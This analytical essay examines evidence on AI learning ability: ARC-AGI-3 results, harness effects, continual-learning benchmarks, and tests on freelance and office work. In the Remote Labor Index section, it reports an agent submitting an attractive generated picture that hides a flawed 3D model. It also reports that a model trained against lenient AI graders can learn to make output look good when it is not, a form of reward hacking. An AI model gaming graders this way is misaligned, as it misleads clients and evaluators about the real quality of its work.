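A direct test of the learning definition would give a system a task it has never encountered, without instructions, and measure how much experience it needs to succeed. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, comes closest to this. Its 135 small puzzle games require the player to work out the rules and goals by playing. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch, but one scored 100% in November.

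### The games and the scoring

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to discover what each action does. The screen never shows numbers, letters or recognisable objects, and colours don't have their everyday meanings (green doesn't mean "go", for example). The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes finishes it. Later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

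The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions. ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition. The private games are harder than the published ones and deliberately different from them.

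The score for each level depends on how many moves the player takes:

(human moves ÷ AI moves)²

If the human baseline is 10 moves and the AI takes 20, it scores 25% for the level. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Because the ratio of human moves to AI moves is squared, blind trial and error earns almost nothing. In practice, ARC Prize saves money by stopping a model once it has used five times the human number of moves, so the AI that needed 100 would be cut off at 50. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

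To set the baseline, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. They made 2,893 attempts, each at a game they had never seen, and the successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes. At first the baseline was the second-best of the ten or so people who tried each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to evaluate could rule out the shortest route, so a lucky tester could set an unfair standard. ARC Prize therefore switched to the median player. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that an excellent player can make up for one poor level. Together the changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

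A typical person scores well below 100% on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's records for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) finished the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the same records that the average tester would have scored 48%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, believed that people reliably score far higher, at 90% or more.

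### Results from March to December 2026

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every developer and leaves the model to keep its own notes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves.

| Model | Released | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By March | 0.5% | – |
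| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Scores at launch were tiny under either baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, when the baseline was the second-best player. The latest standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the latest high scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The results page doesn't label the harness, but Fable's 97.7% can't be standard if its standard score is 81.2%.

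Few models can do this. Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's previous test, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. But it scored only 2.55% on the games. Exploring an unfamiliar environment evidently takes more than finding a pattern in examples someone else chose.

### What the harness changes

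Like other recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before it acts. In July, OpenAI found that the official harness deleted this reasoning after every move. The model could still read its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest moves. OpenAI reran the public games, this time keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it (which it calls compaction). The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

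ARC Prize had good reason to refuse, originally, to use special harnesses for official scores. A team at Duke University had built a harness while working with three of the public games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with the harness and zero without it. On another game, the model scored zero either way. The harness contained strategies that suited some games, so the score partly measured the ingenuity of the people who wrote the harness.

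Preserved reasoning is different because the only information it contains about the games is what the model has worked out while playing. François Chollet made much the same distinction in responding to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer.

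The Provider Adapter is therefore the fairer comparison with people, who also remember their recent thoughts. But it doesn't explain most of the progress, because OpenAI's best score on the standard harness alone rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September.

The lower scores still show how well a model learns when it has to rely on what it writes down. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level. On the standard harness, it scored from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum, and oddly it did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little. So even in games that take a person minutes, Astra's notes left out a lot that it needed. A model whose work has outgrown its context is in a worse position, like a worker who has only notes to go on from one month to the next. But compaction also discards detail,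 and Astra coped with that very well.

### How Astra learned the games

Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand similar to algebra. In one game, the player extends and retracts coloured mechanisms by clicking on controls. Astra numbered the mechanisms, listed each one's length and the coordinates of its controls, and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In another, it tracked the turn count, the player's position and orientation, and whether the player was carrying anything. Notes like these amount to a small model of the game, which Astra could use to work out the result of a move before making it.

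ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for the rules of combat, another for the guards' patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so this run isn't a fair comparison with them, but it resembles how a programmer might approach an unfamiliar system at work.

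ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to need many more moves than people even after it could finish the games. With its reasoning preserved, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 52% fewer moves per level on average. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing, because a leading model that has worked out the rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The size of Astra's lead also suggests that it was not due to changing the human baseline from the second-best player to the median.

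Astra cost about twenty times as much per game as a human tester, but the gap is smaller per finished game because many of the testers' attempts failed. At the 42% success rate on the public games, ARC Prize paid testers about $35 per finished game, which makes Astra about nine times as expensive. The hidden games are harder, so the ratio for those is probably lower. On the other hand, ARC Prize paid testers about $77 an hour before bonuses, more than many remote workers earn.

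When Astra's reasoning was preserved, a full run cost less at maximum reasoning effort ($17,332) than with no reasoning effort ($23,457), perhaps because planning let it use fewer moves.

### Whether the skill was trained in

Nobody outside ARC Prize and its partners is supposed to have seen the hidden games, so developers shouldn't have been able to train a model on them. But they could have trained it on thousands of similar games. Something like this may have happened with ARC Prize's earlier tests, which represent colours as numbers. When ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think some of these puzzles without naming the test or explaining what the numbers meant, the model's reasoning still matched the numbers to the right colours.

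The best evidence about ARC-AGI-3 concerns Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compared the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought training on the genre would produce this pattern.

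Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a poor result on one strange game might be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few of ARC Prize's games while doing much worse overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by much less than one would expect from its ARC-AGI-3 score.

A system can also do well at these games without being a leading general model. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition on the games with a score of 72.56%, using an open-source system that can run offline. Its entry to an earlier round used a model small enough to run locally, which played by writing and running short programs. ARC Prize (2026) noted that tools the team made by hand had hurt that model's play, so the entry was less tailored to the games than one might expect. Still, the team built it to play them, so its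 score isn't evidence that it could learn bookkeeping.

Even if OpenAI did train Astra on similar games, Astra still had to discover the rules of each hidden game, and it did so in fewer moves than people. But it is unclear how far this ability extends. A developer can in principle train a model to learn puzzle games quickly, just as it can train one to reconcile bank statements, and that model might learn other things no faster than before. Based on the Witness results, I think some of the gain is specific to puzzle games and some is general, but those results are for a different model and don't show how much of Astra's gain is general.

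### From games to human-level learning

When ARC Prize released its human data in the spring, it wrote that AGI did not yet exist and offered the dataset as proof. Astra has since closed the gap that the dataset measured, but ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI. This is consistent with its statement at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Failing at the games would have been enough to show that Astra was below the learning threshold. But ARC Prize is right that success isn't proof, because the definition covers every skill a human can acquire, and Astra could match humans at the games and still be unable to learn something else that humans can.

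The games leave out several things that make jobs hard to learn. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can often learn a rule from one observation. Nothing changes while the player thinks. Every game has a definite way to win, and the player knows when a level is over. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made a related objection to ARC Prize's first test, whose puzzles each had a single correct answer.

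For the new claims handler, learning the company's software is quite like playing one of these games. The handler tries a menu, sees what changes and infers how the system works, and on this evidence Astra should be good at it. Finding out that one garage inflates its repair bills is different, because honest and dishonest garages both send some high bills and some reasonable ones. The handler needs many cases and may never get confirmation. People are slow at this too. A model might well be faster, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test that.

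A more common complaint is that the score doesn't count how much a model thinks between moves. That would be a serious flaw in a measure of cost or speed, but it matters less here because the learning definition concerns only how much experience a learner needs.

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can both apply known ideas and invent new ones. Its results may be more relevant to scientific research than to most remote jobs, which rarely require much invention but do require coping with vague goals and unreliable information.

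### Other new tasks within one session

Evidence from outside purpose-built tests is more anecdotal. OpenAI's July article cites Ethan Mollick's demonstration of GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model can't have memorised the game, but its training data probably included a great deal about the first Slay the Spire. People usually build on similar experience too, so someone who has used one accounting package needs much less time to learn the next.

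Languages with almost no presence on the internet offer a cleaner test, because a model probably learned little about them in training. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences in its prompt for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Without further training, the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

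In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock and colleagues later tested which parts of the book had helped. Nearly all the benefit came from its translated examples rather than its explanations of grammar. If that still held for current models, it would be a problem at work, where manuals often explain rules with few examples. But both studies are old for this field, and Astra's ability to turn observations into explicit rules suggests that newer models may do better.

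### The reading that comes first

All of these results concern learning by a pretrained model. When learning from scratch, people need far less language than models do.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on as much text as a child might encounter, allows at most 100 million words. Its organisers chose this limit as roughly the most that a child hears by the age of 13. Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour gives about 230 million words by the age of 20, assuming sixteen waking hours a day. The leading developers rarely publish how much text they use, but Meta trained its open model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words. That is around 50,000 times what the twenty-year-old has heard and read, and over 100,000 times the BabyLM limit. Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, made a similar estimate in 2023, that models receive 10,000 to 100,000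 times as much language as children.

Some researchers think that counting words is misleading because children also learn through their senses. Yann LeCun, one of the three researchers who proposed System M, estimates that a four-year-old has received more data through the eyes alone than Llama 3 received in its training text. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which comes to about 115 terabytes. Llama 3's training text, at around four bytes per token, comes to about 60 terabytes.

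However, most of what reaches the eye is redundant. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing. Children who are blind from birth miss nearly all of LeCun's 115 terabytes and still learn to speak fluently. The senses surely help children understand what words refer to, and a blind child still has touch, hearing and other people's reactions. But the volume of visual data can't be what makes up for the missing text.

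The other candidate is evolution, which some people regard as a pretraining phase that lasted hundreds of millions of years. Evolution can't have stored anything like a library in the human genome, which has about three billion letters. Each letter is worth two bits, so the genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. Llama 3's training text is some 80,000 times larger. Evolution could still have found a very good way of learning and a few useful assumptions about objects and other people, and encoded them compactly. If so, the comparison with pretraining is unfair to models in one respect, since they have to learn from text what children are born with.

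Chollet's formula gives a partial answer, because it counts the priors a learner starts with but not the trial and error by which evolution produced them. A child's priors are whatever evolution left in the genome. Those priors are small, so a child still learns language much more efficiently than a model that starts with random weights.

If we count experience only from the first day of work, as an employer would, Astra already learns some unfamiliar things with less experience than people need. The older gap still matters where a job requires something the model didn't learn in pretraining and can't assemble from what it did learn. A language model may know thousands of games and puzzles from text, which helps it learn the next one, but it has far less to draw on for the biologist's slides and may again need many more examples than a new technician would.

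## Evidence on keeping and building on what is learned

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person about eight minutes, and the player can forget its rules afterwards, but a worker keeps using what they learn. Employers put up with a new bookkeeper's slow first weeks because after six months the bookkeeper knows the clients, makes fewer mistakes and asks fewer questions. An AI agent that is no better after six months than on its first day may still be useful, but it never becomes an experienced colleague. Patel thinks this lack of improvement keeps models out of most jobs.

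### Why new training erases old skills

A model could keep training on each day's work, but this can overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. It happens because a neural network uses the same weights for many skills, and each training step changes them in whatever way reduces the error on the current examples. According to the historical review in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), researchers showed in 1989 that training a network on one task after another could have this effect.

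A toy model with two weights can show how new training erases an old skill. The model predicts how many days late a client will pay an invoice. It adds one weight if the invoice is large and the other if the client is overseas. At the first employer, clients pay large overseas invoices 10 days late, and training has set both weights to 5. The second employer has only domestic clients, who pay large invoices 8 days late. Training on their invoices raises the first weight to 8 and leaves the second at 5, because none of the clients are overseas. The model now predicts that the first employer's overseas clients will pay large invoices 13 days late instead of 10.

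The model could have learned both skills, since the numbers 8 and 2 would fit both employers. To find those numbers, the new training had to include some of the first employer's invoices. Mixing in old examples is called *replay*. Other methods from the 2010s penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, train the updated network to keep giving the old network's answers, or add new parts to the network for each new task.

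An employer can't easily use replay on a leading model, because only the developer has the original training data. The employer could replay its own past work, but that wouldn't protect the model's knowledge of, say, French or tax law.

### What each kind of memory keeps and loses

Most agents avoid the problem by not changing the model's weights. The simplest way is to keep everything in the context. This preserves the exact record, including details that may turn out to matter later. But the model has to process that record again and again, which costs money, and the context eventually fills up. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a very good short-term memory hides the lack of a long-term one. They expect it to fail for work that builds up over days or weeks.

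When a session outgrows the context, Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, automatically summarize the older part. A good summary keeps the goal, the main decisions and the current state of the work. But it can drop the reasons for those decisions, as Patel found, so the model can't easily correct a wrong conclusion.

Searchable notes can last much longer. Mem0, a memory system, picks out and stores facts as the agent works, then searches them at each later step and puts the most relevant ones into the context. The store can grow almost without limit, and a person can read, correct or delete what's in it. But a note is useless if the search doesn't find it. For example, a note that one client always pays late may not come up when the agent prepares a cash-flow forecast that never mentions the client by name.

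A fourth approach changes weights, but only a small set added for each user or employer. In LoRA, a common design, the original weights stay fixed. For a block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, training adjusts two thin blocks, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, whose product the model adds to the original. The thin blocks together contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the large one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a module like this, adjusted continually, could serve as long-term memory.

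Such an add-on could hold habits that nobody can put into words, and switching it off restores the original model exactly. However, one employee's work may not supply enough examples to train it, and later training can overwrite what the add-on learned earlier. Because it is made for one model, the employer would generally have to retrain it whenever the developer released a new model.

Finally, the developer can collect experience from many customers, mix it with older training data to limit forgetting, and train a new version for everyone. This is the best way to build up shared skills, but it loses most local knowledge, partly because customers don't want their competitors to have it. Nothing learned this way is available until the next release.

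Products released in 2026 rely mainly on methods that leave the model's weights fixed. *Continual Learning Exam* describes Codex and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, as having built-in procedures for saving memories and "skills", within which the agent can choose what to keep. If such an agent ran around the clock for a month, its weights would not change, and anything it had gained would be in its files.

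One claimed exception is Grok 4.2, from Elon Musk's xAI. Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, reported that the company promised weekly improvements instead of retraining every few months, but had published no test scores for the model. Even if xAI kept that promise, a weekly update that goes to every user would not teach Grok one firm's local knowledge.

### A score of zero for long-term memory

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero out of ten for long-term memory storage in *A Definition of AGI*. Four of the points were for linking unrelated things, such as a face and a name, or a user and their preferences. Three were for remembering the gist of stories, films and conversations, and three were for exact recall.

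The tester presents material in one session and asks about it in a new one, after the system has had 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. In one example, the system reads a 3,000-word story and later answers questions about the plot and the characters' motives. In another, it learns a three-step procedure for cleaning a certain type of data and should apply it a week later when told to clean a new dataset. The tester turns off external tools such as internet search.

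One of these tasks is to recall a set of 10 to 20 words after 48 hours with at least 90% accuracy, which few people could do without writing the words down. People do write things down at work, and a current agent that can save files should have no trouble recalling the words or a phone number. So the zero mostly reflects the model alone, and a complete agent with notes might do much better.

As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd predicted that GPT-5.4 would do better in an agentic harness, especially on memory.

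People have drawn very different conclusions from the zero. A blog post called *Continual Learning* argues that it makes AGI's arrival impossible to forecast, because nobody can extrapolate from an ability that shows no progress. Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Hiscott were more optimistic in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They thought continual learning needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, but not a new paradigm, and considered it the most uncertain of the remaining gaps.

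A better memory score would also be weak evidence that an agent can learn a job. An agent could recall every invoice it had processed and still repeat a mistake on the next one, so we have to check whether its work improves.

### Agents that repeat related work

Improvement alone doesn't prove that an agent has learned, since the later tasks may just be easier. The better experiments therefore run the same agent twice, once with its past experience and once with its memory wiped before each task. In Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, the measure is:

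gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

The benchmark covers six kinds of work, including sales forecasting, software engineering and poker. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have unhelpful names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

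The largest gain was 25.4%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. When the same model kept a notepad instead, it gained 18.2%. The difference was larger for GPT-5.4, which gained 20.1% with its full history and 7.8% with a notepad. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. That is mostly right, but GPT-5.4 gained 20.2% with the memory system Mem0, about as much as with its full history.

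The researchers also measured separately how well each agent adapted to new conditions and how well it carried old lessons over after a change. GPT-5.4 with its full history adapted well but carried over almost nothing. The old lessons were presumably still in its context, so an agent can fail to use what it knows even when training hasn't overwritten it.

Nobody measured how much people would gain at these tasks, so it is hard to say whether 25% is poor. The models also date from spring 2026.

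#### Students and agents playing the same games

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and people. The researchers wrote 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while working hard doesn't. Agents played most of the games five times and the five hardest ones ten times. Between 21 and 30 college students also tried each game.

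| Player | Best score | Average over all attempts | Gain from first attempts to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Five best students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | +22.2 |
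| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |

OpenCode is an open-source harness that works with models from many developers. The scores are out of 100.

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best students reached higher scores than any agent, but this compares the single best of 20 or 30 students in each game with an agent's average over three trials. Even the students in the second row are roughly the top fifth. The leading agents had higher averages than those students and improved more between their first and last attempts. On this evidence, they learn such games better than a typical student does. However, when a line is fitted through all attempts, the best students improved slightly faster, by 7.3 points per attempt against 6.6 for Opus 5 in Claude Code.

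Memory accounts for nearly all of the agents' improvement. In a simpler harness that wiped everything between attempts, Opus 5 scored 5 points lower on its last attempts than on its first, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, gained only 0.3 points. When Kimi K3 could reread complete records of its earlier attempts, it gained 16.9 points. It did worse with four methods that turned the records into lessons, workflows or revised instructions than with the records themselves. Opus 5, however, scored higher with two of those methods than with the complete records.

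Written lessons can do harm when they go beyond the evidence. In a game about making gems, one combination of ingredients failed, and a method that rewrites the agent's instructions added a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. The agents were also less flexible than the students. After a disappointing attempt, the top three students set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

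At work, the next case usually looks different from the last. Half of the games test how agents handle this by changing the characters, objects or layout each time while keeping the underlying rule. With these changes, Claude Sonnet 5's improvement per attempt fell from 4.9 points to 2.2, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. Opus 5 worked out what one set of bosses wanted and applied the rule to new bosses. Weaker agents sometimes chose whatever was in the same position on the menu as last time.

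These results weaken the argument that nobody can forecast continual learning because it shows no progress. In the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 14.5 points in these games, and Astra, released about two months later, gained 23.8. Moving Sol to Codex helped almost as much as replacing it with Astra, so some of the progress may come from better harnesses.

#### Research and professional work

Experience helps less in a test that resembles technical work. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents sequences of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks. The agents had half an hour for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from one problem to the next, while another started fresh each time.

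A quarter of the way through the half hour, the experienced copies led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the end, that lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better solutions, by 7.6 points. The two strongest models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did slightly worse with experience than without. Most of the comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so the small differences mean little.

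The experienced copies were ahead early because their first working solution came sooner or was better. After that, they didn't improve any faster than the fresh copies. Employers value experienced employees partly because they too start faster, but also because they avoid mistakes that a newcomer would make even with plenty of time. The experiment showed little sign of that second benefit, though the experienced copies had only two and a half hours of experience at most.

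*Continual Learning Exam* tests work that is closer to ordinary jobs. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments, covering 89 roles from finance to healthcare. In one series, an engineer has to decide which fixes an old chip design needs, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, get them through a security review and write a notice for customers. Each assignment draws on the earlier ones, and an agent must pass one before it can start the next.

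With one chance to revise after feedback, the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 28 of the 120 series. The 47.7% understates its performance because it counts assignments the agent never reached as failures. The agent passed 286 of the 378 assignments it attempted, or 76%. That is impressive, since passing requires meeting every item on a checklist that averages 27 items.

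But this doesn't show whether the agent learned anything. It could keep its memories throughout one long run of all 120 series, but the researchers didn't compare it with a copy whose memory was wiped, which they acknowledge would be needed to measure the value of what it retained. Comparing early and later assignments wouldn't settle it either, because the later ones have longer checklists.

None of these experiments covers anything close to six months in one job. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) also compares agents that can build up skills with agents that do each subtask independently. Its sequences are longer, with 100 subtasks in each of five fields, but a claims handler might deal with 100 claims in a few weeks. The evidence shows that agents can improve over several attempts at similar tasks, but not that they keep improving for months.

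### Whether notes and a strong model are enough

Optimists think continual learning requires no new kind of memory. Khoja and Hiscott quote Dario Amodei, who said in August 2025 that models already "learn within the context" and that developers might train them specifically to do this better, or update the weights during a session. The game results support at least the first claim, because the agents improved as much as very good students without any change to their weights.

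The main objection is still that much of what people learn at work is tacit, meaning they can't put it into words. For example, an experienced claims handler may sense that something is wrong with a claim before finding a specific problem.

Qin and colleagues' experiment suggests that notes can fail even when the lessons are easier to state. In one part, every problem began with a fresh session, and agents could learn from the past only through cards they had written about earlier experiments. Each card recorded a claim, the evidence for it and the conditions in which it might fail. Some agents received cards from related problems, while others received cards from an unrelated series. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved final results about as much as the related ones. The benefit may have come from general good practice or from chance, but apparently not from specific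 lessons. Astra's much lower ARC-AGI-3 score when it had to rely on its own notes also suggests that notes can fail.

However, tacit knowledge can also be kept in examples, outside the weights. An editor who can't explain why a joke works can still leave behind 200 drafts with the weak jokes crossed out, and a model can pick up the pattern from them without anyone stating the rule. This may be one reason complete records often did better than summaries. Many remote jobs already have such examples in corrected documents, past decisions and old email threads. A store of well-chosen examples, which the agent searches for cases like the current one, could preserve much of what written rules leave out.

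This would work less well where the important information never reached the computer, or where the skill depends on a slight pattern across thousands of cases that don't all fit in the context. In the second case, the model's weights would probably have to change. These experiments didn't test that, so they don't show whether small add-ons for each employer would help.

On balance, a strong model with files is already capable of a limited kind of continual learning, but this may not be enough for jobs in which experience mostly improves a person's judgement.

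Employers could test whether an agent has learned from its job by comparing it with a fresh copy, which they can't do with a person. After six months, they could give the same week's work to the agent with all its files and to a fresh copy with none. If nobody could tell their work apart, the agent would have gained nothing from its time in the job.

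## Evidence from paid and office work

Most tests of AI on real work give an agent one task of a kind that people do for pay and check whether a client or employer would accept the result. They don't follow the agent through six months in a job. In late 2026 the best agents still fail most of the demanding tests, though they do much better than a year earlier. Whether these failures show that the agents lack human-level learning ability depends on why they fail, because a human-level learner that had never used 3D software would also produce poor 3D models on its first day.

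### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* tests AI agents on 240 projects for which professionals charged about $144,000 in total. The projects include product designs, architectural drawings, animations, games and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues bought most of them from 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork. Three judges compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's.

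The judges decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the job they commissioned. They don't use a checklist because, in early trials, a design could satisfy every item on one and still fall short of professional standards. The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easier when nearly all the work is bad. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the agents improve.

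In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. These were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so it succeeded mostly at cheap ones. GPT-5 completed 1.7%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Fable 5's score covers only the 218 projects evaluated before the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed all the others, its score would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the rest.

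The agents also had better tools in 2026. In the first round, GPT-5 did worse when it could control a computer through its screen than when it could only type commands. For the later round, the researchers used Claude Code and Codex, and let them operate graphical programs. Each agent had a virtual computer with more than 30 professional applications, including Blender for 3D modelling, and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it.

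The rise from 2.5% to 16.1% reflects better harnesses and bigger budgets as well as better models. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* judged that the first round probably understated what the models could do, but noted that top scores were still below 5% after the set-up improved. Fable 5 then scored about twice as much as Opus 4.8, which comes from the same developer and presumably ran in the same harness. Much of the later gain must therefore come from the model. The 16.1% score predates GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best agents could probably do better now.

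#### How the agents failed

The agents' failures in 2025 were often crude. Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of submissions, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%, and some submissions had more than one of these problems. Agents supplied eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. They did well at making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designing logos and writing code for interactive charts. Scale AI, which helped create the index, concluded that agents were good at making things from scratch but poor at complex editing and at following a precise brief.

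By 2026 some failures were harder to see. Fable 5 designed a ring that was clearly better than earlier agents' attempts but looked unprofessional on closer inspection. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the building made with an image generator, but its 3D model was still flawed. A judge could discover the flaws only by opening the model and checking its geometry. A client who didn't check might not find out until a builder tried to use the model.

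When the researchers tried replacing the human judges with AI, the AI judges were much too generous. The Decoder reported that they gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its real score and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times, which would have made both models appear to beat Fable 5's 16.1%. AI critics may overlook the same faults, which limits how much they can help an agent improve its work. A model trained by reinforcement learning against such a grader can also learn to make its pictures attractive even when the buildings in them are bad.

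#### What the index leaves out

The index excludes work with clients or in teams, as well as projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. It also leaves out back-end programming, the part of software that users don't see, because the judges couldn't easily assess it on their web-based platform. Including back-end programming would probably raise the scores, because programming is one of AI's strongest areas, but including work that requires repeated conversations with a client might lower them.

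The index also contains a lot of design, audio and video work, because many freelancers sell it. Claims handlers and tax accountants don't need 3D modelling software such as Blender. The 16.1% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of remote jobs that machines could do, and it may be too low for jobs that consist mainly of text and numbers.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an attempt to automate the work of its own staff, which involves writing and analysis. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, gave AI agents three tasks that people at the organisation had done. The agents failed all three, though Ho expected AI to manage them by the end of the decade.

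Epoch then expanded this into the Epoch Automation Reports, which use 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*), each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

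In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. The models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst at tasks that involved judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

#### Why 65% is a failed task

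A manager would have rejected every one of these submissions or sent it back for revision, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that Epoch could hand over 65% of the work.

Suppose a task has 20 criteria, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. At 65% per criterion, it would meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. At 95%, it would meet them all 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Real errors tend to occur together, so these figures understate how often a model would meet every criterion, but its average score can still rise a great deal before it completes many tasks.

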